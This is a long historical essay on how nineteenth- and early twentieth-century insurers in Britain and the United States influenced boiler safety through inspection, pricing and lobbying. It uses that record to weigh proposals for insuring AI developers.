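# How insurers set safety standards for boilers, electricity and fire, and whether they could do so for AI

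## How insurance can work as a safety rule

An insurer takes a fee in advance and pays if an accident happens, so it has its own reason to prevent accidents. From the 1850s to the 1920s, insurers in Britain and the United States tried to prevent them by inspecting steam boilers, paying for tests of electrical equipment, grading cities on their defences against fire and writing model codes that governments later adopted. Legal scholars call it "regulation by insurance" when a private company does part of a safety regulator's work through its contracts.

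Some writers on AI policy treat this record as a precedent. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) cites boiler inspection and Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body that fire insurers backed in the 1890s, to support a law that would make AI developers carry liability insurance. But he expects insurers to price correctly only the harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the "insurable layer", and he warns that bearing a risk does not by itself make an insurer a good judge of it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a stronger claim in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They trace a history from Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in eighteenth-century Philadelphia through electric light and cars to AI, and think insurance can do for AI what it did for Philadelphia. All three have worked for the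 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers of AI, so they have a commercial stake in that conclusion.

The history of boiler, electrical and fire insurance could show that insurers can work out for themselves what makes a dangerous technology safe, or only that they can require every customer to use a method engineers have already found. The difference matters for AI because insurers can't require a method nobody has found, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, see little agreement on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing.

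### Premiums, owners and two old problems

The price of an insurance policy is called the premium. Insurers set it to cover the claims they expect (the probability of a loss times the amount they would pay), their expenses and a margin. Underwriting means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers can later judge how well their underwriters chose by the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums received.

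Insurance can go wrong in two well-known ways. One is moral hazard, where people tend to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. The other is adverse selection, where the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy. If an insurer charges everyone the average price, careful owners find it too expensive and leave. The average claim among those who stay then rises, so the insurer has to raise the price, and the cycle can repeat.

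Both problems arise because the customer knows something the insurer does not. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) think economists have overemphasized this. Most of the later argument responds to that article. Their condensed version for the Cato Institute gives the example of a homeowner who knows whether the house has sprinklers, while the insurer is more likely to know how much sprinklers help because it can compare claims from many houses.

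An insurer's incentive to prevent losses also depends on who owns it. Shareholders in a stock company benefit from prevention only if lower claims lead to profit or new customers before rivals force premiums down. Policyholders own a mutual and share its surplus and losses, so the people who pay for precautions also receive the savings. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a survey of the economics literature, Trout (2025) concludes that specialised insurers, especially mutuals, are best at limiting moral hazard.

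### The insurer's tools

An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover. Weil gives the example of aviation insurers, which have long tied their policies to the airworthiness of the aircraft and the qualifications of the pilot. The customer has to meet such a condition before buying the policy, and the insurer can refuse a claim after an accident if the customer broke the condition.

Insurers can reward a precaution with a lower price and leave the choice to the customer. Car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium of an owner who fits Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover a stolen car, according to the Cato Institute article. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare a premium that follows risk to a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Customers take the precaution if it costs them less than the discount saves, whereas a legal standard binds everyone alike.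 Insurers can base prices on listed features of the property (schedule rating) or on the customer's own record of claims (experience rating). They can also require a deductible, meaning that the customer pays the first part of every loss.

Insurance can work as a safety rule only if the insurer knows the facts, which it can learn by inspection. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to look at how a landfill is built. A cheaper method is to have customers fill out a questionnaire, accept their answers, and investigate only the few who later claim, cancelling the policy if the insurer finds a material falsehood. This gives customers a reason to be honest, but the insurer learns of a hidden defect only after the accident.

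Refusing cover is an insurer's harshest tool, and its force depends on how badly the customer needs the policy. If a bank will not lend on an uninsured house, the fire insurer gains a power over the owner that it would not have alone. But a refusal improves safety only if the customer can do something to reverse it. A company that cannot buy cover at any price does not learn which precautions to take. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 for AI exclusions (an exclusion removes a named kind of loss from a policy). CSIS credits insurers with disciplining new technologies since the age of steam, but it calls these exclusions regulating by withdrawal.

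Insurers also pay for research and lobby for laws. In 1959, American car insurers founded a highway safety institute, which rates cars by crash test, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) says this work contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It may have, but the institute opened more than halfway through the century, and the paper does not estimate how much of the fall was due to insurers.

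*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, has a longer list, with seven kinds of regulatory activity. One is managing claims, which can reduce what an insurer pays without making anyone safer.

### When prevention pays

All these tools cost money, and a profit-seeking insurer spends it only for a return. For an inspection the test is simple. Let c be what the inspection costs, p₀ the yearly probability of a loss without it, p₁ the probability with it, and L the sum the insurer would have to pay. The inspection pays the insurer only if

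c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a mill owner insures a boiler for $10,000. The boiler has a 5 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year without inspection, and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. Inspection cuts the risk by 4 in 1,000, which saves the insurer an expected $40 a year. If the inspection costs $25, the insurer sends an inspector.

Suppose that an explosion would also do $30,000 of harm to workers and neighbours, which the policy does not cover. The inspection is then worth $160 to everyone combined (4 in 1,000 times $40,000), but still only $40 to the insurer, because the insurer does not pay for the additional harm. If the inspection cost $60, the insurer would not make it, even though the town as a whole would benefit.

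The size of L therefore depends on the contract and the law as much as on the explosion. A deductible lowers it, a policy limit caps it and an exclusion can reduce it to zero. Liability insurance raises it, because the policy also pays for harm to other people whenever a court would make the customer pay. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's example, a car insurer that covers only the driver's own injuries has reason to favour heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside but do more damage to everyone else. A liability insurer has to pay for that damage, so it charges for it in the premium.

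Spillovers also affect whether prevention is worth paying for. If an inspection leads to repairs that last ten years and the customer moves to a rival after one, the rival gets most of the benefit. But an insurer with policies on a whole street gains more when one house becomes fire-resistant, because the neighbours' houses are also less likely to catch fire. Trout uses this case to argue that insurers can supply protection that no single homeowner would pay for. An insurer pays for a research study once, and the result may lower the risk on every policy it holds, so the benefit is multiplied by the number of policies. A small company will seldom find research worthwhile alone, but a few large ones that share the cost may, which is roughly how the car insurers came to fund their institute.

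A liability insurer pays when a court would hold its customer responsible, so it can save money either by making accidents rarer or by making responsibility harder to prove. If legal defence costs less than prevention, the insurer will spend on lawyers rather than engineers. Trout, who is generally optimistic, calls this the most severe way in which regulation by insurance can fail. He favours clear and strict liability rules because they leave less for lawyers to contest.

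### Safer than what?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance can reduce the moral hazard that textbooks blame it for, because insurers are well informed and compete with each other. Insurers hold claims records that courts and agencies lack and, unlike agencies, lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs and win customers from its rivals. They do not claim that insurance reduces moral hazard in every market, and they concede that insurers' incentives will sometimes diverge from society's.

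Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, replied in 2022 that insurers do inspect, set conditions and adjust prices, but that this usually isn't regulation. A policy makes its holder less careful, and they think the insurer's efforts almost always just offset some of that carelessness. To count as regulation, those efforts would have to reduce the risk below what it would be without the policy. They think the obstacles to that are formidable and that the empirical evidence is increasingly against it.

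The two sides disagree about the baseline and about how often insurers improve on it. The mill boiler shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the owner kept the risk at 3 in 1,000 while uninsured, then let it rise to 5 in 1,000 after buying the policy. An inspection that cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000 makes the boiler safer than it was before it was insured. A weaker inspection that cuts it only to 4 in 1,000 still saves the insurer $10 a year, so the insurer would buy it for $5, even though the boiler would remain more dangerous than it was without insurance. The insurer compares the risk after inspection with 5 in 1,000, but the public ought to compare it with 3 in 1,000.

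Much of the evidence that people cite compares insured people with other insured people, as an insurer would, rather than with the uninsured. Trout reports a study by Jin and Vasserman of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer still. But when Cohen and Dehejia studied the spread of car insurance in 2004, they found strong signs of moral hazard, meaning that drivers took less care once they were insured. Both results can be true, because monitoring can make insured drivers much safer without fully making up for the care they stopped taking when they became insured.

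Trout argues that insurers can improve safety only where something has already weakened customers' incentive to take care. If customers took the right amount of care before they bought insurance, an insurer could not improve safety and might reduce it. One such weakness is that a firm may be "judgment-proof", with too few assets to pay for the harm it could do, and so have little to lose from a disaster. A premium would make the firm pay for some of that possible harm now, but the firm has no wish to buy the policy, so the argument usually ends in a call for compulsory cover. Incentives are also weaker where managers are overconfident or where competitors share the benefits of a firm's safety research. Trout finds all of these problems among AI developers. This seems the most useful way to frame the question, though it establishes only that insurers could help. Whether they do depends on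 what they can observe and what they can afford to pay.

Insurance might fail to make AI safer for two other reasons. First, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group profit from danger, since nobody would buy fire insurance in a world without fires. Other scholars dispute that insurers act on this incentive. Second, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that most cyber insurers set premiums by a firm's size and industry. If AI insurers do the same, a developer that spends more on safety won't get a lower premium. Trout replies that even a crude premium rises with the scale of the business and so restrains how much a company does. That is true, but boiler inspectors were there to enforce care, and a crude premium gives a company no reason to be more careful.

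An insurer has both the means and the motive to make an activity safer under five conditions:

- It has loss data, or a good substitute, from which to estimate the probability of an accident and how far a given precaution lowers it.
- An inspector can find the dangerous defect before the accident, for less than the expected saving in claims.
- The insurer can pay the losses. Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders together because they share a cause, can exhaust its capital, and harm beyond that point drops out of its sums.
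- The insurer gains from prevention: the saving reaches its owners, and preventing harm costs it less than contesting liability.
- Customers cannot do without cover, because a law, a lender or a trading partner demands it, so they accept the insurer's terms rather than walk away.

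## Boiler inspection and insurance in Britain

No British law in the 1850s required factory owners to have their boilers inspected. Engineers and manufacturers in Manchester founded an association in 1855 that sold inspection without insurance, and from 1859 rival companies there sold the two together. The association and the companies competed for the same customers, so comparing them helps to show what insurance added to inspection.

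### Why boilers burst

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. From the early nineteenth century, engineers used pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines cheaper to run but put more strain on the boiler. Many owners did not understand the danger. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes users who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy who had complete charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

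Much of the force of an explosion comes from the hot water. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and some of the water turns to steam at once, which widens the tear and throws the pieces apart. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Marten, the chief engineer of a Midlands boiler insurer, compared each cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds pressure to a pound of gunpowder.

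Bartrip gives the recorded toll from boilers on land, which a parliamentary committee published in 1870:

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

The early figures are almost certainly too low, and part of the later rise reflects better records and more boilers. But between about 1840 and 1869 deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, so the growth of steam power does not explain the whole rise.

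Marten attributed boiler explosions to ordinary causes, whereas some juries and engineers blamed gas forming inside the boiler. Of 219 British explosions in the four years to 1870, he put 95 down to faulty construction or repair, 62 to faults that only a periodic examination could find, and 54 to things a careful attendant should have prevented. The other 8 were uncertain or had outside causes. The most common physical cause was a plate that had worn out, corroded or burnt. He believed that periodic examinations would have detected nearly all the faults, though he worked for a company that sold them. The inspector had to get inside the boiler and its flues, because testing a boiler with pressurised water was unreliable. Some dangerously corroded boilers had passed that test at twice their working pressure.

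The basic precautions were known four decades before the first company began to insure boilers in Manchester. According to Marten, a parliamentary committee concerned with steamboats recommended in 1817 that boilers be made of wrought iron, have two safety valves, and be inspected and tested. Insurers and inspectors could help by getting owners to follow such advice and by keeping better records of what went wrong when owners did not.

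### Inspection with and without cover

Sir William Fairbairn, an engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, proposed the first scheme. By 23 January 1855 he had enrolled 271 of the 635 steam users invited to join what later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2 and a further 30 shillings a year for each boiler (a pound was 20 shillings). The association's inspectors examined the boilers regularly and sent each owner a written report. They could only advise, and the association lost no money if a boiler they had inspected burst.

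Fairbairn later admitted that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users had joined the association. Bartrip says the lack of insurance deterred some of the others. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester to sell inspection and insurance together, as Hartford Steam Boiler later did in the United States. The association lost both customers and staff to the new company. According to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, its first chief inspector, Robert Longridge, left in 1858. By 1871 he was writing the annual report of a boiler insurer.

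The association's committee at first refused to offer insurance, arguing that it would increase accidents by encouraging "a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded". This was a concern about moral hazard, although the committee did not use the term. But customers wanted cover, and the association lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, accepting financial liability if one exploded. Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name. In the same year, partly to make up for the lost trade, Fairbairn offered the government the association's services in return for an annual grant and a fee for each visit, but the Home Office let the offer lapse.

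The association seems to have inspected well both before and after it had money at risk. The miners' leader Thomas Burt said in an 1879 parliamentary debate, recorded in Hansard, that nobody had died in 25 years from the explosion of a boiler under its inspection. The association carried no financial risk for the first nine of those years. By 1879 it looked after about 3,000 boilers. At the national rate of one explosion a year for every 2,000 boilers, a group that size would have had three explosions every two years, and in the 1860s each explosion killed one or two people on average. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain this record, though the figures come from the association's admirers and its members may have been unusually careful.

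Insurance had a clearer effect on the number of customers. In 1879 the National Boiler Insurance Company had 7,200 boilers under inspection, more than twice as many as the association, which had started earlier. Most owners were apparently more willing to pay for inspection if it came with insurance. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, the association became part of a boiler insurance company in 1932.

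### The £100 policy

Bartrip reports that owners often insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because this was a cheap way to get it inspected. But insurers with so little to lose sometimes decided that inspection was not worth the trouble.

Insurers had little incentive to inspect boilers, judging by the inspection inequality, under which an inspection pays the insurer only if it costs less than the expected saving in claims. If an inspection removed all of an average boiler's 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of exploding, it would save the insurer one shilling a year on a £100 policy. The association charged 30 shillings a boiler. Even if a visit cost the insurer only 10 shillings, it would pay for itself on a £100 policy only if the boiler's risk was at least 1 in 200, ten times the average. At a cost of 30 shillings, inspecting an average boiler would have been worthwhile only on a policy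 of £3,000 or more. An explosion at Batley, in Yorkshire, did about that much damage in 1880 and killed 16 people.

Insurers inspected most of these boilers anyway, because customers were paying for inspection and a company that neglected it could lose its reputation. The Manchester association had much the same incentive before 1864. This incentive works poorly if customers cannot tell a good inspection from a bad one, or do not know that the inspector has skipped part of the job.

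That appears to have happened at Halifax, where a boiler explosion killed a partner in the firm, the manager and four workmen. The Inangahua Times, a New Zealand newspaper, printed an account by the Manchester association's chief engineer in *Steam Boilers* (1880). The owners had insured the boiler since 1871, but nobody had examined its inside for more than four years. They had received no warning and thought it perfectly safe. The engineer concluded that competent inspection cost an insurer more than letting boilers burst and paying compensation. He was criticizing his competitors, but his claim about costs holds for small policies.

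One remedy, which the *Bradford Observer* suggested in 1879, was to make an insurer that had neglected an inspection liable for the real damage. But the policies did not cover most of the harm to people. Bartrip notes that for much of the century, insurance against harm to the public was considered contrary to public policy. Injured workers could rarely recover anything from their employers either. Under the doctrine of common employment, a worker's claim failed if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the injury, and workers in a large factory could seldom prove that the owner had been personally negligent. Insurers therefore had little financial reason to consider the people around a boiler when deciding how carefully to inspect it.

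An inspector could find a defect and still fail to get it repaired, so a larger policy would not have solved every problem. In 1895 eleven boilers blew up together at Redcar and killed twelve men. The owner had insured them as a group for £500, or about £45 each. Two members disagreed about the insurer's conduct in a Commons debate of 1900, reported in Hansard, but on both accounts it had kept insuring boilers it thought dangerous. One said that the insurer had found the problem but had not insisted on a remedy for fear of losing the customer. The other defended the company, saying that its engineers had told the owners "over and over again" that the boilers were unsafe and had tried to get them replaced, and that it would have refused to sign a certificate of safety if the law had required one.

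### The campaign against state inspection

The association and the insurers disagreed about cover, but both opposed compulsory inspection by the state. Fairbairn had said that the association was meant partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill under which the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, would register and inspect the country's boilers. The association proposed better inquests instead. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company warned the government that official inspection would be expensive, inconvenience owners and hold back improvements in design. He suggested that the government recommend the services of his company and others like it. In July directors of another insurer travelled to London to lobby members of Parliament. The bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate.

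They tried again in 1870, and the House of Commons appointed a Select Committee to take evidence and report. The committee was hardly neutral, since its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Nine members represented Lancashire, where the association and several insurers had their business, and four were cotton spinners. Engineers, boiler makers and people from the inspection and insurance companies gave most of the evidence, and no trade union official gave any.

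Witnesses estimated that Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers. Hiller thought independent inspectors examined fewer than 20,000, which would leave more than four in five without such an inspection. Even so, the committee rejected every form of compulsory inspection in 1871. It considered explosions, particularly those that inspection could prevent, too rare to justify compulsion. It also feared that owners would take less care if somebody else had approved the boiler, an objection the association had once made to insurance. The committee proposed instead to hold owners responsible for their machinery and their employees, to require the owner of a burst boiler to prove that the cause was beyond his control, and to have officials investigate every explosion. Bartrip has no doubt that these proposals would have brought the insurers and inspection societies more business, but Parliament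 did not pass them at the time.

In the 1879 debate, several supporters of state inspection answered the argument about responsibility by pointing out that people had said the same about mines and factories, which had become safer once the government inspected them. The Home Secretary accepted that inspection had worked there but did not think the country was ready for government inspection of boilers.

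The private bodies could fairly claim to have done more about explosions than the government had. They examined boilers, investigated accidents and published the causes. But Bartrip believes that the association's inspection service almost certainly delayed government intervention. Opposition from the private bodies was also the main reason union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, compulsory insurance or the licensing of boiler attendants failed in the 1880s. By 1900, however, the association's members were the chief supporters of a bill to make registration and inspection compulsory, provided that private inspectors could do the work.

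### The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882

Before 1882, the only official inquiry into most explosions was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. Few jurors understood boilers, and juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death. The jury also ruled the Batley explosion an accident, although the owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve. The government ordered a scientific investigation, and a court then convicted the owner of manslaughter and sentenced him to twelve months in prison.

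Hugh Mason, a cotton manufacturer who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, introduced a bill drafted by the association. He hoped to persuade owners to join one of the voluntary associations, and told the Commons that the bill's object was not to enforce inspection, according to Hansard. The resulting Act of 1882 required notice of explosions to be sent to the Board of Trade, which could then order an inquiry even if no one had died. A court of inquiry could make a negligent owner pay costs. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a boiler or to license the person in charge of it, and one member said that the bill as drafted would not be "a bit of use". Hansard also records a minister telling the Commons that the new system would cost only the salaries of an engineer, a surveyor and a clerk.

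By 1900 the Board had held 1,189 inquiries. Thomas Gray, a Board official, wrote in his reports that "accident" was the wrong word for these explosions, because most of the boilers were in bad condition from age or corrosion and many owners had not tried to find out. Alfred Emmott, a member of Parliament and director of a boiler insurance company, said in the 1900 debate that the inquiries had been an enormous help in getting owners to accept inspection and, in many cases, to buy insurance. Public investigations gave owners a reason to worry about explosions even when they did not expect to pay damages.

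### Were inspected boilers safer?

Inspected boilers exploded less often than others, but careful owners were also more likely to have their boilers inspected. In the 1879 debate Burt reported that the National company had one explosion a year for every 7,080 boilers, compared with one in 2,000 for the country. Emmott gave broader figures in 1900. Each year about 7 insured and inspected boilers exploded, and at least 21 others. He thought there were 90,000 to 100,000 boilers in the first group and 50,000 to 60,000 in the second, although a minority of the second group had some inspection. At the middle of those ranges, the rates are about 1 in 13,600 and 1 in 2,600, a fivefold difference. Emmott also made an assumption less favourable to his own industry, that the country's 150,000 boilers were split equally between the groups, which makes the difference threefold.

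Both owners and insurers influenced which boilers were insured. A witness told the Select Committee in 1870 that the firms that paid for inspection were those that kept their boilers in good order anyway. The safest customers were therefore the keenest buyers, which is the opposite of adverse selection. Insurers also turned bad boilers away. The chairman of the National company said that it could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy, and he knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Others went to second-hand dealers, who sold them to small manufacturers. When a rejected boiler exploded, it was counted among the uninsured, so the refusal had improved the insurer's figures without preventing the explosion.

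A rough calculation suggests that differences in owners' care do not explain the whole gap. Emmott attributed about five of the seven yearly explosions among insured boilers to faults by attendants, which an inspector could not have prevented. Marten had attributed a quarter of explosions in the late 1860s to attendants. If the same share applied to uninsured boilers in 1900, attendants caused about five explosions a year in that group too, among a little over half as many boilers. Uninsured owners would then have had nearly twice as many such explosions per boiler, but if care explained the whole gap, they would have had about five times as many. However, Marten's figure comes from a different period, and an insurance director had reason to classify explosions as impossible to prevent. The calculation also omits the effect of insurers rejecting worn-out boilers. Inspection probably did prevent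 explosions, though fewer than the fivefold gap would suggest.

The evidence that inspectors could foresee explosions is better. The National company had six explosions in the nine years before the 1879 debate, and its inspectors had already pointed out defects in five of those boilers. In the only serious case, the owner had ignored strong advice to make repairs, and the inspectors had no power to stop the boiler. Hiller told the Select Committee that most of his customers were reluctant to shut a boiler down for examination, which left the company to either cancel the policy or inspect only the outside.

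The association's later record is weak evidence that its inspections prevented explosions. In 1896, according to Grace's Guide, only one of the 44 explosions it had recorded in the past year was in a member's boiler. If it still inspected about 3,000 of the country's 150,000 boilers, or 2%, about one of the 44 explosions would have been in a member's boiler even if inspection made no difference.

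Inspection also failed to prevent some explosions. In a Board of Trade report for 1913–14, Moggridge listed 68 explosions, 29 of them in equipment under inspection by outside bodies. Material defects may have caused 15 of those 29, but did not cause the other 14. These figures do not give a failure rate for factory boilers, because the legal definition of a boiler also covered ships' boilers, steam pipes and the heating tubes in bakers' ovens.

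### What brought the decline?

Deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 29.5 a year in the first 17 years of the 1882 Act, even though the Act covered more kinds of equipment. Emmott's figures, which count only boilers that generated steam, show explosions falling from 56 a year in 1866–75 to 28.3 a year in 1888–97, while the number of boilers grew. According to Hansard, however, the President of the Board of Trade said in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871. He had no firm count of boilers and was probably using the Act's broad definition of an explosion. Emmott's 28.3 explosions a year among 150,000 boilers give a rate of about one in 5,300.

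The number of boiler explosions fell before Parliament changed the law, from 66 in 1870 to 36 in both 1880 and 1881, according to Bartrip's yearly figures. The Employers' Liability Act, which made it easier for injured workers to claim, was passed only in 1880, and public inquiries began with the Act of 1882, so neither can have started the decline. Explosions averaged 39 a year from 1882 to 1885, so neither Act produced a sudden drop. They may have helped to keep the number low as more boilers came into use.

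Better boilers are a more plausible cause of the early fall. From 1865 makers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. Bartrip lists these improvements alongside private inspection, better-trained workers and the new liability law, but does not estimate how much each contributed. He concludes that private inspection never effectively controlled explosions, because owners could refuse it.

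That judgment fits 1870, when inspectors saw fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers, better than it fits 1900, when they saw about 60 percent. On Emmott's likelier figures, uninspected boilers still exploded at a rate of about 1 in 2,600 in the 1890s, not far below the rate for all boilers in 1871. They should have become much safer if better construction had caused nearly all of the decline in the explosion rate. Their rate stayed high partly because the uninspected group had come to contain the oldest and worst boilers. Even allowing for that, the spread of inspection probably accounts for a substantial part of the decline after 1870, and insurers were responsible for most of that spread.

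But the insurers never reached the owners who most needed them. Emmott himself told the Commons that the worst boilers would escape inspection unless the law made it compulsory. He also said that experts recognized no common standard of boiler safety, four decades after British companies had begun to insure boilers. In 1900 the Home Secretary proposed that a competent engineer should examine every factory boiler, inside and out, at least once a year. Compulsory examination eventually became law, and under the *Factories Act 1961* a factory could not use a steam boiler unless it had been examined within the prescribed period.

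## American boiler insurance and the boiler code

The insurer HSB traces its origins to a club that young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, started in 1857 to discuss science and everyday life. By the company's account, the members often discussed boiler explosions. They reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection, and that an insurer with its own money at risk would inspect properly. Members of the club founded the company, which opened in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, seven years after a Manchester company first sold inspection and insurance together.

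Hartford had the American market to itself for 17 years. This gave it an unusually good reason to demand repairs, since a customer could not take the repaired boiler to a rival insurer. A competitor opened in 1883 but soon failed. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a 1916 paper for actuaries, Fitch counted thirteen companies in the business, most of them liability insurers that had added boilers to their other lines.

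### From application to policy

Hartford inspected boilers before insuring them. An agent approached the owner, and they set a date for a preliminary inspection. In 1888 a Pennsylvania firm's boilers exploded a few days before their scheduled inspection. The owners sued Hartford for $10,000, although they had not signed an application or paid a premium, and the judge dismissed the case.

In February 1869, Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside, according to the company's report, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. They found 226 defects and classed 26 as dangerous. Owners or attendants had overloaded 22 safety valves, and one valve had corroded and stuck in its seat. One inspector tapped a corroded boiler plate with a hammer to test its soundness, and the hammer went through. Hartford condemned four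 boilers as beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them.

The owner then had to make repairs. Hartford said it had insured no boiler until it was in good condition. This was stricter than the practice of the British insurer at Redcar, which went on covering boilers it thought dangerous. Hartford's inspectors kept returning after coverage began. The company had about 2,500 boilers in its care in early 1869. When a plate ruptured in one of them, in Providence, an inspector went there at once and Hartford paid for the repair.

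Hartford regularly published its defect counts, which informed engineers and advertised its service. It also used them to criticize public inspection. State and city laws required only a test with pressurized water, which could not reveal scale (mineral deposits) or internal corrosion. Hartford said its inspectors had found many badly weakened boilers in places where the law already required a yearly test. Hartford had an interest in criticizing its public competitors, but Marten had found the same weakness in the pressure test in Britain.

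### What the premium paid for

Hartford's founders had little data when they set their first prices. Fitch thought they had looked at the English companies' limited experience but relied mostly on their own judgment. They charged between 1 and 1.5 percent of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30, and the rate rose with the steam pressure. In Fitch's example, an owner insured two boilers for $750 each and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, for a total of $4,000. The premium was $40 at 80 pounds of pressure and $60 at the highest rate.

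Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income. If that share applied to the $40 policy, Hartford spent $20 a year on inspecting the plant. To recover the $20 through lower claims, inspection had to remove a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a $4,000 loss. About one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, so a plant with two average boilers had a risk of about 1 in 1,000. American boilers may have exploded more often, but the rate would have had to be five times the British one for inspection to pay for itself, even if it prevented every explosion.

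So on a small policy the customer was mainly buying inspection, as in Britain. The $30 minimum probably helped Hartford avoid the problem of the British £100 policy, because even the smallest customer paid enough to cover a visit. Fitch thought inspection was a sensible purchase, since a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one. He also warned that an insurer that spent less on inspection risked a proportionally larger rise in its loss ratio.

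Insurers gave up percentage rates entirely in 1913. They now sold blanket policies, in which one sum covered the whole plant, other people's property and the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. A percentage of that sum was a poor guide to the cost of inspection, which depended on how many boilers there were and how far the inspector had to travel. Fitch proposed a formula that priced inspection and losses separately:

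Premium = (25N + L) + (2M + 0.10NM)

Here N is the number of boilers and M is the insurance in thousands of dollars. The first bracket pays for inspection, commissions and administration: $25 for each boiler, plus a district charge L where travel is expensive. The second bracket pays for losses. It charges $2 for each thousand dollars of cover, plus ten cents per thousand for every boiler, because each additional boiler adds some risk. For a plant with two boilers, the formula gives these premiums before the district charge:

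| | $4,000 of cover | $200,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and expenses | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Losses | $8.80 | $440.00 |
| Total | $58.80 | $490.00 |

The larger policy gives the insurer a much stronger reason to inspect. If an inspection costs $50, it pays for itself on the $4,000 policy only if it cuts the yearly chance of a total loss by at least 1 in 80. On the $200,000 policy, a cut of 1 in 4,000 is enough. Fitch wrote that policies of several hundred thousand dollars were no longer unusual, partly because states had passed laws that made employers pay more to injured workers. Those laws gave insurers a financial interest in the safety of the people around the boiler, which British insurers had lacked for much of the nineteenth century.

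The formula has no term for a boiler's age, condition or use, although Fitch knew these mattered. Street railway and power companies had a higher than average loss ratio, while sawmills had more accidents than those companies, at least partly because they looked after their boilers badly. Fitch offered the formula only as a way to calculate basic premiums, so insurers may have adjusted the result. But under the formula itself, a careful owner paid the same as a careless one. Boiler insurers influenced safety by inspecting boilers and refusing cover, and apparently much less through price.

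Fitch also admitted that insurers could not calculate what he called the catastrophe hazard, the chance and cost of a very large accident. He compared the attempt to predicting an earthquake from the dates and damage of earlier ones. Insurers had once considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average, which limited what a single explosion could cost them. By then, a disaster under a large blanket policy could produce a loss ratio worse than any they had seen. In 1894, thirty-six boilers exploded at once in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, and in 1909 the explosion of three boilers in Milwaukee caused a loss of about $125,000.

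The ten-cent charge was partly a provision for such events, but Fitch gave no data to justify its size. Under his formula, an insurer collects $2.10 towards losses for each thousand dollars of cover on a single boiler. At that rate, it would need a year's loss charges on about $119 million of cover to pay for one explosion costing $250,000. Companies increasingly passed on part of their largest policies through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Fitch mainly advised them to provide the best possible inspection. Boilers remained insurable, even though he had not justified the charge mathematically, because even a terrible explosion usually damaged only one site. Fitch considered the catastrophe hazard far smaller than in fire insurance, though boiler insurers also had far less premium income to meet it.

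### What the defect counts can show

In 1915 Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous, according to a table that Fitch reprinted from the company's magazine. Defective tubes and flues made up 30 percent of the dangerous defects. The most common defect was scale stuck to the metal, with 42,673 cases, but the inspectors classed only 1,557 of these as dangerous. Over ten years they had found nearly 1.7 million defects.

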